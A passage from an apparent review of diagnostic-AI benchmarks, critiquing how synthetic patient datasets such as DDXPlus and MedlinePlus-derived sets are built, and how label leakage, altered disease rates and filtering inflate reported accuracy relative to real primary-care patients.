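The Human Phenotype Ontology is a standard vocabulary for the abnormalities that accompany human diseases, with terms linked to thousands of rare disorders. Using the SymCat method, He and colleagues generated synthetic patients from these links. Their system, BSODA, diagnosed 76.2% of the patients correctly with 500 rare diseases and 67.0% with 1,000. In later work, He and Chen reached 88.4% with 500 diseases and 63.0% with 1,000. All four scores are higher than BSODA's 55.7% on 200 SymCat diseases, despite the larger number of possible diagnoses. Rare disorders often have distinctive signs, which probably helps.

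Unusually, He and colleagues also tested BSODA on real patients after training it on synthetic ones. It correctly diagnosed 34% of 83 cases from health records (margin of error about 10 points) and 61% of 43 cases from a set of published patients (about 15 points). The first group covered only 37 diseases and the second only 18, so these tests should have been easier than picking from 500. He and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the symptoms in the database and those of actual patients. They don't give a synthetic score for the same 37 diseases, so the exact size of the drop is unknown.

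More synthetic test patients would not have revealed this problem, because they would have come from the same database. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of artificial medical text, makes the same point about models that learn from such text. It recommends training on synthetic data and testing on real data as the most trustworthy check, but finds that few studies do this.

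### Why 893 diseases were easier than 200

Yuan and Yu thought SymCat's patients were too sparse to be realistic, so they built a new set from MedlinePlus, a public health information website. They took disease articles that had both a "Symptoms" and a "Tests" section, used software to pick out the medical terms, and removed ambiguous terms by hand. This gave them 893 diseases, 1,252 symptoms and 860 medical tests. The table compares their method with INS-DS, an earlier system they rebuilt.

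| Test set | Yuan and Yu's accuracy | Questions | INS-DS accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymCat, 200 diseases | 68.8% | 9.0 | 46.1% | 2.8 |
| SymCat, 300 diseases | 60.4% | 9.4 | 39.6% | 4.5 |
| SymCat, 400 diseases | 55.5% | 10.0 | 31.6% | 3.2 |
| MedlinePlus, 893 diseases | 96.2% | 3.4 | 71.3% | 1.3 |

On a set with more than twice as many diseases as the largest SymCat set, the method makes far fewer errors and asks roughly a third as many questions. Most of this difference comes from how the program makes the patients, which the paper's appendix describes.

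A MedlinePlus patient opens with 2.9 symptoms on average, whereas a SymCat patient opens with one. The MedlinePlus patient also has, on average, 6.5 of the 8.3 symptoms in the article, which means few patients lack the typical signs of their disease.

The symptoms are also more specific to particular diseases. From Yuan and Yu's figures, the average symptom belongs to only about six of the 893 diseases (893 × 8.31 / 1,252). Some of this specificity may come from the articles' wording rather than from medicine. The entry for type 1 diabetes lists "hunger" and "feeling hungry" as separate symptoms, along with "inability", presumably a fragment of a longer phrase. If two articles describe the same complaint in different words, a program can use the wording to tell the diseases apart.

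The biggest difference is that the program adds a disease's medical tests to the patient's symptoms, and the agent can ask about them in the same way. Diseases and patients both average 5.3 tests, so it appears that every patient gets every test on their disease's list. Patients with the same disease therefore give identical answers about tests.

The opening complaints must provide more information about the disease than all the questions together. Identifying one of 893 equally likely diseases takes $\log_2 893 \approx 9.8$ bits of information. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so 3.4 questions provide at most 3.4 bits. Even allowing for the 3.8% of patients whom the method gets wrong, almost six bits have to come from the opening complaints.

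Experimental results support this. INS-DS reached 71.3% accuracy after an average of 1.3 questions, although its questions almost never uncovered a symptom the patient had. When Yuan and Yu set their agent to stop very early, it asked an average of 0.67 questions per patient and was still right 77.2% of the time. With the same setting on 200 SymCat diseases, it was right 30.9% of the time.

### The Sjögren example

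Yuan and Yu print one interview in full. The patient has Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease that typically causes dry eyes and mouth, and reports a cough and joint pain. The entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, starts at 2.075.

| Question | Answer | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Physical exam | Positive | 1.344 |
| Blood tests | Negative | 0.414 |
| Complete blood count | Positive | 0.133 |
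| CT scan | Negative | 0.099 |
| Chest X-ray | Positive | 0.077 |
| Electrocardiogram | Negative | 0.043 |

The agent then correctly diagnoses Sjögren syndrome. It never asks about dry eyes or a dry mouth.

If these answers were test results, a patient couldn't have a positive complete blood count while every blood test was negative, because a complete blood count is a blood test. In this dataset, "positive" means that the disease's entry names the test. The Sjögren entry apparently includes "complete blood count" but not "blood tests". Likewise, a "positive" physical exam means only that the entry mentions one.

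So when the agent asks about a test, the answer gives it information about the MedlinePlus article on the patient's disease. In a clinic, nobody could answer such a question without already knowing the diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the input includes information derived from the correct diagnosis. The "negative" answer about blood tests produces the largest fall in entropy in the interview, from 1.344 to 0.414.

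Yuan and Yu interpret the interview differently. They write that the agent's preference for examinations is consistent with how doctors work, since examinations matter more to a diagnosis than superficial symptoms. But doctors learn from the results of examinations, and this dataset contains no results. Yuan and Yu also present the example as evidence that a negative answer can be informative. That is true in general, but the negative answer here reflects the wording of an article.

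The starting entropy of 2.075 corresponds to about eight equally likely diseases if the paper uses natural logarithms, and about four if it uses base 2. So a cough and joint pain are enough to narrow 893 diseases down to the equivalent of about eight at most. A doctor who heard only those two complaints would have to consider many more, including flu.

The 96.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would diagnose real patients. It does show that the method can search a large table efficiently, which REFUEL could not do. REFUEL asked all 15 allowed questions without ever giving a diagnosis, so it scored 0%.

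### How DDXPlus was made

DDXPlus is the synthetic dataset researchers in this field now use most. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) built it with a medical knowledge base from Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company. The knowledge base was compiled much more carefully than SymCat. It draws on more than 20,000 medical papers, and several doctors reviewed its disease descriptions to make sure they included unusual presentations.

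DDXPlus uses 49 of the 440 diseases in the knowledge base, all from a single group associated with cough, sore throat and breathing problems. The group is broader than it sounds, since it includes anaemia, Ebola and inguinal hernia. But a patient with a rash or a painful knee would usually have a disease that isn't in the dataset.

The generator works as follows:

1. It draws an age and a sex from census figures for New York State. It also gives each patient a 25% chance of recent travel, because some of the diseases occur only in certain regions.
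2. It draws a disease according to how common the disease is for someone of that age, sex and region, after some changes to the rates.
3. It draws the patient's symptoms and antecedents, which are facts from the medical history such as smoking or an earlier illness. It treats them as independent given the disease, age and sex, except where the knowledge base says that one depends on another. For example, a patient has a pain location only if the patient has pain.
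4. It sends the complete patient to a commercial diagnosis program, which returns a differential diagnosis.

The result is about 1.3 million patients, with an average of ten symptoms and three or four antecedents each. Some questions allow answers other than yes or no, such as where the pain is. With SymCat, a system would have to ask about each body part in turn.

In step 2, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised every rate below 10% to 10% and lowered every rate above 100% to 100%. (A rate can exceed 100% because people may catch the same illness several times a year.) A disease that affects one person in 100,000 each year is therefore sampled as if it affected one in ten, a 10,000-fold increase. Without the upper limit, three conditions (upper respiratory infection, viral pharyngitis and anaemia) would have made up more than half of the dataset, and without the lower limit some diseases would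 hardly have appeared. The limits make sense for a training set, but a system that learns these rates will greatly overestimate how likely real users are to have rare diseases.

For eight of the 49 diseases, the rate of new cases was missing for some groups of patients, so the generator used the share of people who have the disease at a given time instead. The two figures can differ greatly for an illness that lasts years. Fansi Tchango and colleagues call this a major limitation.

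### The patients who were thrown away

The commercial program in step 4 uses rules its makers derived from the same knowledge base. Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave it all of a patient's symptoms and antecedents at once and answered "no" to anything else it asked. They discarded the patient if the program had not finished after 30 exchanges or if its list did not include the disease the generator had assigned.

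They say the disease might be missing from the list because the program is imperfect or because the patient has too few symptoms to suggest it. Both kinds of patient are hard to diagnose. The doctors had made sure that the knowledge base included unusual presentations, and this step removes those that the commercial program failed to recognise.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of patients have typical symptoms and 20% have unusual ones. The commercial program lists the true disease for 98% of the typical patients but only 40% of the unusual ones, so after the filter, unusual patients make up 9% of the dataset instead of 20%. If a new system is right about 95% of typical patients and 50% of unusual ones, the filter raises its measured accuracy from 86% to 91%, though the system itself is no better. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the description of this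 step doesn't include the number of discarded patients.

The filter also makes the benchmark depend on one company's product, because it keeps only patients for whom that product listed the true disease. A system that would also miss the discarded patients' diseases therefore loses no points to a better system that could diagnose them.

The reference differentials are also the product's own output, except that Fansi Tchango and colleagues deleted diseases outside the chosen 49, because the program can name any of its 440 diseases. They removed an average of 1.8 diseases per patient, which together held about 10% of the probability. A real doctor might have needed to rule out these diseases.

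### Scores near 100%

Fansi Tchango and colleagues tested two systems on DDXPlus, starting each with the patient's age, sex and one finding. An adapted version of Yuan and Yu's method ranked the true disease first for 99.2% of patients, after collecting fewer than seven answers on average. BASD, a simpler system that learns from examples rather than by reinforcement learning, reached 97.2% after about 18 answers.

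The commercial program was given all the findings but ranked the true disease first for just over 70% of the same patients. The new systems probably scored higher because they learned the generator's patterns from a million examples, including its altered disease rates, rather than because they contain more medical knowledge. The commercial program was built for real patients and designed to ask about the diseases that carry the greatest risk.

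One of the paper's sample patients, a 79-year-old smoker with stabbing chest pain that gets worse with exertion, illustrates the difference. The commercial program puts unstable angina first at 26%, followed by stable angina and a possible heart attack. The true disease, a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), comes seventh at 6%. A doctor who reviewed the case agreed that a pneumothorax would be rare at her age and wanted thorough questions about her heart. But her record mentions a previous pneumothorax and relatives who have had one. A system that has learned which parts of a patient's history go with which disease could probably get the "right" answer from those two facts alone.

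Fansi Tchango and colleagues likewise thought that a single correct label was a poor goal for a diagnostic system, so they included differentials in the dataset. When they trained the two systems to name only the true disease, the systems' lists of possible diseases matched the reference lists badly, with an average score of 31 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and surplus diseases. Training on the differentials raised the score to 78 for Yuan and Yu's method and 84 for BASD. The 99.2% result comes from training a system to name only the true disease, which the paper advises against.

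### The case for synthetic patients

Researchers still have good reasons to use these datasets. An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more patients than any public collection of consultations contains, and privacy rules make it hard to share real records. He and Chen give both reasons, and add that researchers need to know whether their methods can handle thousands of symptoms. REFUEL's failure on MedlinePlus is useful evidence on that question, even though the patients are unrealistic.

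Synthetic records also avoid the missing answers and doubtful diagnoses of real consultations. A synthetic test can compare two systems with very little statistical noise on anything that depends only on how they search for a diagnosis, such as which one needs fewer questions to reach the same accuracy.

DDXPlus has other advantages. It gives each disease a severity level, so researchers could count dangerous misses separately. The dataset is free to use, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues openly state most of its weaknesses, including the altered rates, the independence assumption and the discarded patients. They also report that the company tested its program on real patients in acute primary care and compared its lists with those of doctors, but they give no results. They warn against deploying a model trained on DDXPlus without rigorous evaluation and a check that it suits the people who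 will use it. The main problem is that later papers repeat the size of the dataset more often than these warnings.

### DDXPlus in 2025 and 2026

Now that language models are available, most researchers test an existing model on a small sample of DDXPlus, often turned into text, rather than train a system on its million patients. *H-DDx* (2025), which describes DDXPlus as widely adopted, uses 730 cases to score differential diagnoses. *C-PATH* (2025) builds artificial conversations from 5,000 records for a triage assistant. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite the records as dialogues between doctor and patient, then tests how well models judge their own confidence on them. Rewriting the records makes the language more natural, but the symptoms are still independent of one another.

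*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) creates 200 test cases from only 50 patients by showing the models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence for each patient. The sample includes one patient for each of 48 diseases and two with anaemia, so the rarest disease counts as much as the most common one. With 50 patients, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Samples this small give up the main advantage of synthetic data, which is the ability to test on many patients, usually because running large models costs money.

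Language models' scores on DDXPlus vary widely. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), GPT-4o diagnosed 91.6% of DDXPlus patients correctly and Claude 4 Sonnet 94.6%. In *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), the much newer GPT-5.4 interviewed simulated patients from the same dataset and was right about 60% of the time. Models have not got worse since GPT-4o, so the difference must come mostly from how the two groups presented the cases and scored the answers, and a DDXPlus score means little without those details.

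*MoBayes* uses a language model to handle the conversation and a separate program to calculate the probabilities. The program treats symptoms as independent and takes its probability table from counts in DDXPlus's own training records. With a small, cheap language model, the system got 78% of 50 patients right, compared with 60% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone. These patients give the program nearly ideal conditions, because their generator also treats symptoms as independent and the program's table is a close copy of the generator's.

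Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran another test, in which a large language model supplied both the table and the patients. They compared *MoBayes* with the same large model working alone. The two were about equally accurate on the cases where they committed to a diagnosis, whereas *MoBayes* had led GPT-5.4 by 17 points on that measure on DDXPlus. They emphasise that *MoBayes* matched the large model's accuracy using a much cheaper model, which is an advantage. But much of its accuracy lead on DDXPlus probably came from the table.

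*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) merges DDXPlus records to create patients with up to four diseases and adds one or two unrelated complaints. Given the full record, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right set of diseases for 11% of patients, and the best of six models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so for 26%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up a weight for each finding, recovered 79% to 99% of the sets, depending on the number of diseases.

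The paper fairly concludes from this result that the records contain enough information to identify the diseases, so missing evidence doesn't explain the language models' errors. But the result also shows how regular the patients are, since adding up weights is close to the ideal method when symptoms are independent. GPT-5.6 had to rely on medical knowledge, without information about how this generator makes patients. Even among patients with a single disease, it gave exactly the right answer for only 30%, partly because naming one extra disease counts as an error.

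Some researchers now check their results on other kinds of cases. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) studies how models weigh individual findings. It uses 500 DDXPlus patients because their records separate symptoms from medical history. It then looks for the same broad patterns in 400 cases written in the style of published case reports, but its more detailed conclusions come mainly from DDXPlus.

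## How far are the benchmarks from the illnesses and symptoms people report?

The test sets have shorter disease lists than the ones doctors use. Craven, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *Why do children under 5 years go to the GP in Lambeth*, needed 489 codes to sort the reasons young children in one London borough saw a general practitioner (GP). The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which doctors use to record diagnoses, has more than 14,000 codes. Prabhu, Kannan and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, estimate that a few thousand would remain after merging similar codes.

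| List | Diseases or reasons for a visit | Symptoms and other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Muzhi | 4 | 67 |
| Dxy | 5 | 41 |
| IMCS-21 | 10 | 331 |
| DDXPlus | 49 | 223 |
| Knowledge base behind DDXPlus | 440 | 802 |
| GP visits by under-fives in Lambeth | 489 | Included in the 489 |
| ICD | Over 14,000 | Included in the 14,000 |

DDXPlus includes only a ninth of the diseases in its own knowledge base, though it is large compared with the older sets of four or five diseases, as *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) notes.

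Counting codes exaggerates the gap, because a few common complaints make up most visits. In Lambeth, nine codes account for just over half of all recorded complaints, and 29 codes account for three quarters. A short list could therefore cover many patients if it contained the right diseases.

### What share of visits would the benchmarks cover?

The Lambeth figures come from 96,078 visits by 22,189 children under five. Muzhi and Dxy also mostly cover childhood illnesses, so their diseases can be matched to the Lambeth codes.

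| Complaint in Lambeth | Share of complaints | In Muzhi | In Dxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 13.55% | Yes | Yes |
| Diarrhoea, with or without vomiting | 3.45% | Yes | Yes |
| Lower respiratory infection | 2.31% | As bronchitis | As pneumonia |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 0.87% | No | Yes |
| Rhinitis | 0.83% | No | Yes |
| Total covered | | 19.3% | 21.0% |

Each dataset covers about a fifth of the complaints, even when every lower respiratory infection is counted as bronchitis or pneumonia. Choosing the four most common codes in Lambeth would have covered 36%. Neither dataset includes two of those codes, eczema and rash, which together outnumber upper respiratory infections. IMCS-21 covers at least 30%, but 13 percentage points of that come from cough, fever and constipation, which it treats as diseases.

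These are shares of complaints rather than of visits, although 81% of the visits involved only one complaint. London parents visiting a GP may also have different worries from Chinese parents writing to a website, so the totals are only a rough guide.

DDXPlus covers all ages but mostly respiratory diseases, so the best available indicator of its coverage is the share of visits that involve respiratory complaints. *Work Content of General Practitioners in Beijing, China* describes 1,100 consultations, in which these complaints made up 27% of patients' reasons for coming and 19% of the health problems doctors dealt with. *Walk-In Appointments*, a study of family medicine in central Portugal, puts them at 30% of consultations. *Reasons for encounters and psychiatric comorbidity in an urban Bavarian primary care* reports that they were only 13% of reasons for visiting an out-of-hours service,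 while muscle, bone and joint problems were 36%. A reasonable guess is that DDXPlus covers between an eighth and a third of visits.

People who use symptom checkers may differ from GP patients. The most common first complaints on Symptomate, such as fatigue and abdominal pain, are not the ones DDXPlus focuses on. *Patients in general practice share a common pattern of symptoms* cites an estimate that only 5 to 25% of people contact a GP because of a symptom. Even with a possible warning sign such as blood in the urine, only about half do. People probably enter many symptoms into a free app that they never take to a doctor, and GP records can't show how common those symptoms are.

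### How disease frequency changes a diagnosis

A benchmark can get the frequencies wrong even for the diseases it covers. Suppose a certain set of findings occurs in 90% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people with a cold. In a test set with 500 patients of each kind, 450 pneumonia patients and 50 cold patients have the findings, so a patient in this set who has them has a 90% chance of having pneumonia.

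Now suppose that pneumonia is only 1% of cases. Among 1,000 patients, ten have pneumonia, and nine of those have the findings. The other 990 have colds, and 99 of those have the findings. That makes nine pneumonia patients out of 108, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia}\mid x)}{P(\text{cold}\mid x)}=\underbrace{\frac{P(x\mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(x\mid \text{cold})}}_{9}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{cold})}}_{1/99}=\frac{1}{11}$$

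where $x$ stands for the findings. The findings are equally strong evidence in both cases, and only the starting frequencies differ.

DDXPlus falls between these two cases because its generator raises every disease rate below 10% to 10%. If 99 in 100 people catch a cold each year and one in 100 gets pneumonia, the rate for colds stays at 99% and the rate for pneumonia rises to 10%. The odds of pneumonia become 9 × 10/99, which is a probability of 48%. A system that has learned the benchmark perfectly would output 48% when the right answer for real patients is 8%. It would also output 48% for a disease that affects one person in 100,000, where the right answer is about 0.01%.

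After this adjustment, the disease rates in DDXPlus differ by at most a factor of ten. In Lambeth, upper respiratory infections are about 250 times as common as the average complaint outside the top 29. Muzhi's frequencies are even flatter than those in DDXPlus. In Muzhi, 21% of patients have functional dyspepsia, nearly as many as have upper respiratory infection. Functional dyspepsia isn't among Lambeth's 29 most common codes, the least common of which has a share of 0.64%. Chinese doctors may use the label more often than British ones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

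*H-DDx* describes its 730 test cases, a smaller sample of DDXPlus, as representative because they keep that dataset's mix of diseases, but the mix is not representative of patients.

If a system gives probabilities, it is easy in principle to correct them by multiplying each disease's probability by its real rate divided by its benchmark rate, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In the example, this turns 48% back into 8%. The correction assumes that the benchmark's patients have realistic symptoms for their disease. It also requires the real rates, which vary with age, place and season.

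### Illnesses that are not on the list

A longer list of possible diseases makes diagnosis harder, even if the patients stay the same. Kannan, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy vs. coverage trade-off in patient-facing diagnosis models*, trained programs on the records of about 79,000 outpatients at Stanford and tested them on patients with 39 diseases. When the programs could choose only among those 39, their first answer was right 49.6% of the time on average. With 100 more diseases on the list, the figure fell to 33%. The correct disease was among the top 20 answers 90.8% of the time with the short list and 83.6% with the long one.

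The training data contained the same number of cases for each disease, which gave rare diseases the same weight as common ones. With realistic frequencies, the drop would probably be smaller. Still, the result means that accuracy figures for systems with different disease lists aren't directly comparable.

If a patient's illness is not on the list of diseases a system can diagnose, every diagnosis it can give is wrong, and the best it can do is decline to answer. Prabhu and colleagues tested this with synthetic patients. They trained programs to diagnose 160 very common diseases, then tested them on patients with those diseases and patients with 160 unlisted diseases, chosen because their symptoms resemble those of the listed ones. For example, the list includes actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun exposure, but not melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

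One program answered "none of the above" whenever its confidence was low. Another learned "none of the above" as an extra category, using examples of 160 further diseases. Each can be made more or less cautious, which gives the following trade-off:

| Unlisted patients wrongly given a listed disease | Listed patients diagnosed correctly: low-confidence rule | Listed patients diagnosed correctly: extra category |
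|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.8% | 79.3% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| 30% | 93.4% | 95.8% |

The extra category helps, but making either program more cautious still greatly reduces its accuracy on common diseases. Cutting the error rate on patients with unlisted diseases from 30% to 10% lowers the better program's accuracy on common diseases by 16 points. Real use would probably be harder, because the researchers could measure the error rate on these patients and set the level of caution accordingly, while a company doesn't know which unlisted diseases its users have.

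When the reference differentials for DDXPlus included diseases outside the dataset's list, Fansi Tchango and colleagues considered grouping them under "other pathologies" but decided to delete them. As a result, "something else" is never a possible answer.

### Symptoms without a diagnosis

Many visits to a doctor end without a disease being diagnosed. Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues (2024), in *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care*, examined 503,001 GP visits in the Finnish city of Vantaa. In 13.5% of them, the doctor recorded only a symptom, most often abdominal or pelvic pain. The true share is probably higher, because doctors recorded no diagnosis at all in nearly 10% of visits, and some may choose a disease code just because the symptoms fit it.

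Other countries report higher figures. *Course of psychological symptoms and the initial management strategies in general practice* cites studies in which GPs recorded a symptom in 36% of cases in Denmark and 58% in the Netherlands. Coding explains some of the difference, since Danish researchers count back pain as a symptom while the ICD lists it as a diagnosis.

Lehto and colleagues explain that GPs often see an illness too early to tell whether it will develop into a recognisable disease or go away. The best answer may then be "No diagnosis yet, come back if it gets worse". Benchmarks in which every patient has a disease count that answer as an error. IMCS-21 partly avoids this problem by including labels for cough and fever.

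Most benchmarks also describe the patient at a single moment. In the Portuguese walk-in clinics, symptoms had lasted a median of three days, but the longest had lasted a year. Muzhi would record a cough that began yesterday and one that began last winter as the same "yes", although they suggest different illnesses. Real records don't always include duration either, and it was missing from the notes for a fifth of the Portuguese consultations. A test that ends with the first conversation also can't show whether a system would change its assessment when the patient returns.

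### Several conditions at once

The consultations in Beijing involved an average of 2.5 health problems each. *A Morbidity Survey of South African Primary Care* found a lower average of 1.3 diagnoses per consultation across 18,856 consultations. In *Physical examination performed by general practitioners in 5 community health service institutions*, another Beijing study, patients came about existing chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, more often than about new symptoms. When a patient already knows they have high blood pressure, a symptom checker needs to work out which symptoms the condition or its treatment could explain.

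*CLIMB*, the 2026 benchmark that merges patient records, tests whether language models can identify several conditions in the same patient. Kesmen and colleagues built 800 patients from DDXPlus and 800 from ePOCT+, a decision guide for treating sick children. In each group, 200 patients have one condition, 200 have two, 200 three and 200 four. The model under test is given the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and a list of possible conditions. It can ask up to 20 questions before giving its diagnoses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plays the patient.

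When the six models had to interview the patient, none named exactly the right set for more than 10% of patients from either source. The table shows how often the two best models named exactly the right set for the DDXPlus patients, first from the full record and then by interview.

| Conditions | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, interview |
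|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring an exact match is harsh, but conventional scoring is too lenient. If a model gets credit for naming any one of the patient's conditions, its score rises with the number of conditions because more answers count as correct.

Kesmen and colleagues also found that, in patients with two equally severe diseases, GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose symptoms opened the conversation about twice as often as the other one. When the opening complaint included two symptoms that both diseases share, it found the second disease in 51% of patients, compared with 37% when those symptoms belonged only to the first. But the share of patients in whom it named both diseases rose only from 27% to 32%. When the researchers made it continue to 20 questions with patients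 who had four conditions, it found only 1.9 of the four conditions on average, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

The patients are still artificial. Each DDXPlus patient has only one disease, so the researchers used a language model to estimate how often the diseases occur together. For ePOCT+, they had counts from about 36,800 real records. To make a DDXPlus patient with two diseases, their program mostly adds one record's findings to another's, and for scales such as pain it keeps the higher value. It doesn't model how one illness changes the symptoms of another. Few real patients would have four undiagnosed diseases from the DDXPlus list at once, so the results for two conditions are probably the most relevant to practice.

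### What MTDiag adds

*MTDiag* combines patients from three sources. Chouayfati and colleagues assigned standard codes to every patient's symptoms and diagnoses, so that a lay description and a medical term for the same symptom can count as a match.

| Source | Cases | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | About 1.3 million | A differential diagnosis for every patient | Real patients and realistic disease rates |
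| MIMIC-IV | 68,346 | Real emergency patients from a Boston hospital | People who see a GP or stay at home |
| Published case reports | 415 | Rare and unusual illnesses | Ordinary ones |

About 95% of the cases come from DDXPlus, so an average over the whole collection would mostly be a DDXPlus score. Separate results for each source would be more informative. The case reports are also freely available online, so language models may have been trained on them.

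Chouayfati and colleagues wanted to study emergency patients who could plausibly have consulted a chatbot instead, so they excluded people who came by ambulance, rated their pain above eight out of ten or needed immediate resuscitation. The ambulance and pain rules alone removed 37% of the remaining patients who went home and 59% of those admitted to hospital. Excluding unconscious patients makes sense, but someone with chest pain might well ask a chatbot whether to call an ambulance, and the rules exclude many of the people for whom that answer matters most.

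*MTDiag* addresses two of the other gaps, symptom timing and lay wording. Its format has fields for when a symptom began, how long it has lasted and how often it occurs, although DDXPlus patients come with little of this information. The researchers used UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like chatbot users, to imitate lay wording. So far each patient has only a standard set of phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that real people describe the same symptom in very different ways. A DDXPlus patient's opening complaint is also still a random finding from the record, which may not be what a person would mention first.

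The paper doesn't compare language models on the new dataset, so nobody can yet say whether a model that does well on the synthetic patients also does well on the real ones.

### Do results carry over to other data?

A good way to measure the effect of these gaps would be to train a system on one dataset and test it on another. Few studies do this, partly because the datasets cover different diseases and use different names for symptoms. One exception is the test of BSODA described earlier, in which the system did much worse on real patients with rare diseases than on synthetic ones.

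Kannan and colleagues tested their programs on later records from the same hospital and on 45 written cases that other researchers had used to test public symptom checkers. Both tests used the short list of 39 diseases.

| Program | Test | First answer right | Right answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20,771 later records | 54.2% | 79.0% |
| Logistic regression | 45 written cases | 50.7% | 75.1% |
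| Neural network | 20,771 later records | 56.1% | 82.1% |
| Neural network | 45 written cases | 48.4% | 69.8% |

The neural network was slightly more accurate on the hospital's own records, but its accuracy dropped more on the written cases. With 45 cases, the margin of error is about 15 points, so even the larger drop could be due to chance. Kannan and colleagues also excluded visits from the hospital records if the patient received a different diagnosis within 30 days, which probably removed some of the patients whose first diagnosis was wrong.

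Some tests that sound like they measure transfer between datasets are much narrower. *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* takes all its patients from DDXPlus and calls a patient "out-domain" if the opening symptom differs from the one in the two examples shown to the model.

Chouayfati and colleagues cite a review of 39 medical benchmarks in which language models' accuracy was as high as 90% on knowledge questions but about 45% on practical diagnostic tasks. Because the tasks also differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the patients, but it suggests that a high exam score is a poor guide to how well a model diagnoses.

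### Language models need no closed list

Language models can name any disease and accept lay wording, so they avoid a limitation of the older systems that the tests still have. DDXPlus doesn't test a model's knowledge of melanoma, because none of its patients have it, and *CLIMB* gives its models a list of conditions to choose from.

Disease frequency is also still a problem. A language model has probably learned from its training text that colds are more common than pneumonia, but nobody has adjusted its estimates to match the people who use it. Realistic estimates can even lower its score on a benchmark with altered disease rates. Suppose the findings in the earlier example favoured pneumonia by 12 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. A cold would still be the right answer for 89% of real patients with those findings, but under DDXPlus's adjusted rates, pneumonia would be right more often than a cold.

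The difficulty with several conditions remains, since all six models in *CLIMB* were language models. A chatbot can also tell someone that it is too early for a diagnosis, but a test that requires it to name a disease will mark that response wrong. If the chatbot asks how long a cough has lasted, a simulated patient based on a Muzhi record can't answer.

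## Does a correct diagnosis mean that the system asked the right questions?

Most of the tests described so far give full credit for a correct diagnosis, however the system reached it. The system may have made a lucky guess, or it may have needed only the opening complaint, as Wei and colleagues' classifier did in 59% of Muzhi cases. Where colds are far more common than pneumonia, a program that diagnoses every chest complaint as a cold would also often be right, but it would miss every case of pneumonia.

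### Shortcuts that work until the patients change

A system can also learn a shortcut. Suppose it has to tell bronchitis from diarrhoea in children, and the two are equally common. In its training records, 95% of the children with bronchitis cough and 5% of those with diarrhoea do, so a system that asks only about coughing is right 95% of the time. Then a wave of colds arrives, and 40% of the children with diarrhoea cough as well. The same system is now right only about 78% of the time. One that also asked about the child's stools might have scored only slightly higher on the first group, but it would lose much less on the second. (The numbers are invented.)

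Lin and colleagues call this problem "distributional inquiry bias" and tested two versions of their agent for it. One version diagnoses from the answers it has. The other imagines many possible sets of answers to the unanswered questions, then diagnoses each of these imaginary patients. When training and testing used the same simulated patients, the second version was 2.4 percentage points more accurate on both Muzhi and Dxy. When the test patients' missing answers came partly from records that the agents had not trained on, its lead grew to 8.8 points on both datasets. That is only about 12 of Muzhi's 142 test patients, but it shows that two systems with similar accuracy on the patients they trained on can differ more when tested on others.

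### A score for relevant questions

Macherla, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *MDDial*, proposed a reliability score that counts a correct diagnosis only if enough of the questions concerned the right disease. They built 2,116 English dialogues about 12 diseases by slotting the symptoms from patient records into ready-made sentences. Each dialogue that a system conducts gets a symptom score:

$$S=\frac{C}{N}\sum_i f(s_i),\qquad C=\frac{\min(N,N_0)}{\max(N,N_0)}$$

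Here $f(s_i)$ is 1 if the symptom in question $i$ belongs to the patient's disease and 0 if it doesn't. $N$ is the number of sentences in the system's dialogue and $N_0$ is the number in the original dialogue. A case counts as reliable if the diagnosis is right and $S$ is at least a chosen threshold $t$.

For example, a system might ask three questions, two of them about symptoms of the right disease, and then give its diagnosis, for a total of four sentences. If the original dialogue also had four, $C$ is 1 and $S$ is 2/4, which just passes at a threshold of 0.5. This calculation counts only the system's sentences, though the paper doesn't specify that. If the patient's sentences counted too, questions would make up less than half of any dialogue, and no case could reach 0.5.

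DialoGPT, the better of the two small language models tested, diagnosed 47.5% of patients correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, its reliability score was below 0.2, so more than half of its correct diagnoses failed the check on questions. It never recognised coronary heart disease, traumatic brain injury or external otitis (inflammation of the ear canal). It mentioned tinnitus (ringing in the ears) only 22% as often as the test dialogues did, and chest tightness with shortness of breath 45% as often. Asking about these symptoms might well have helped with an ear complaint or heart disease.

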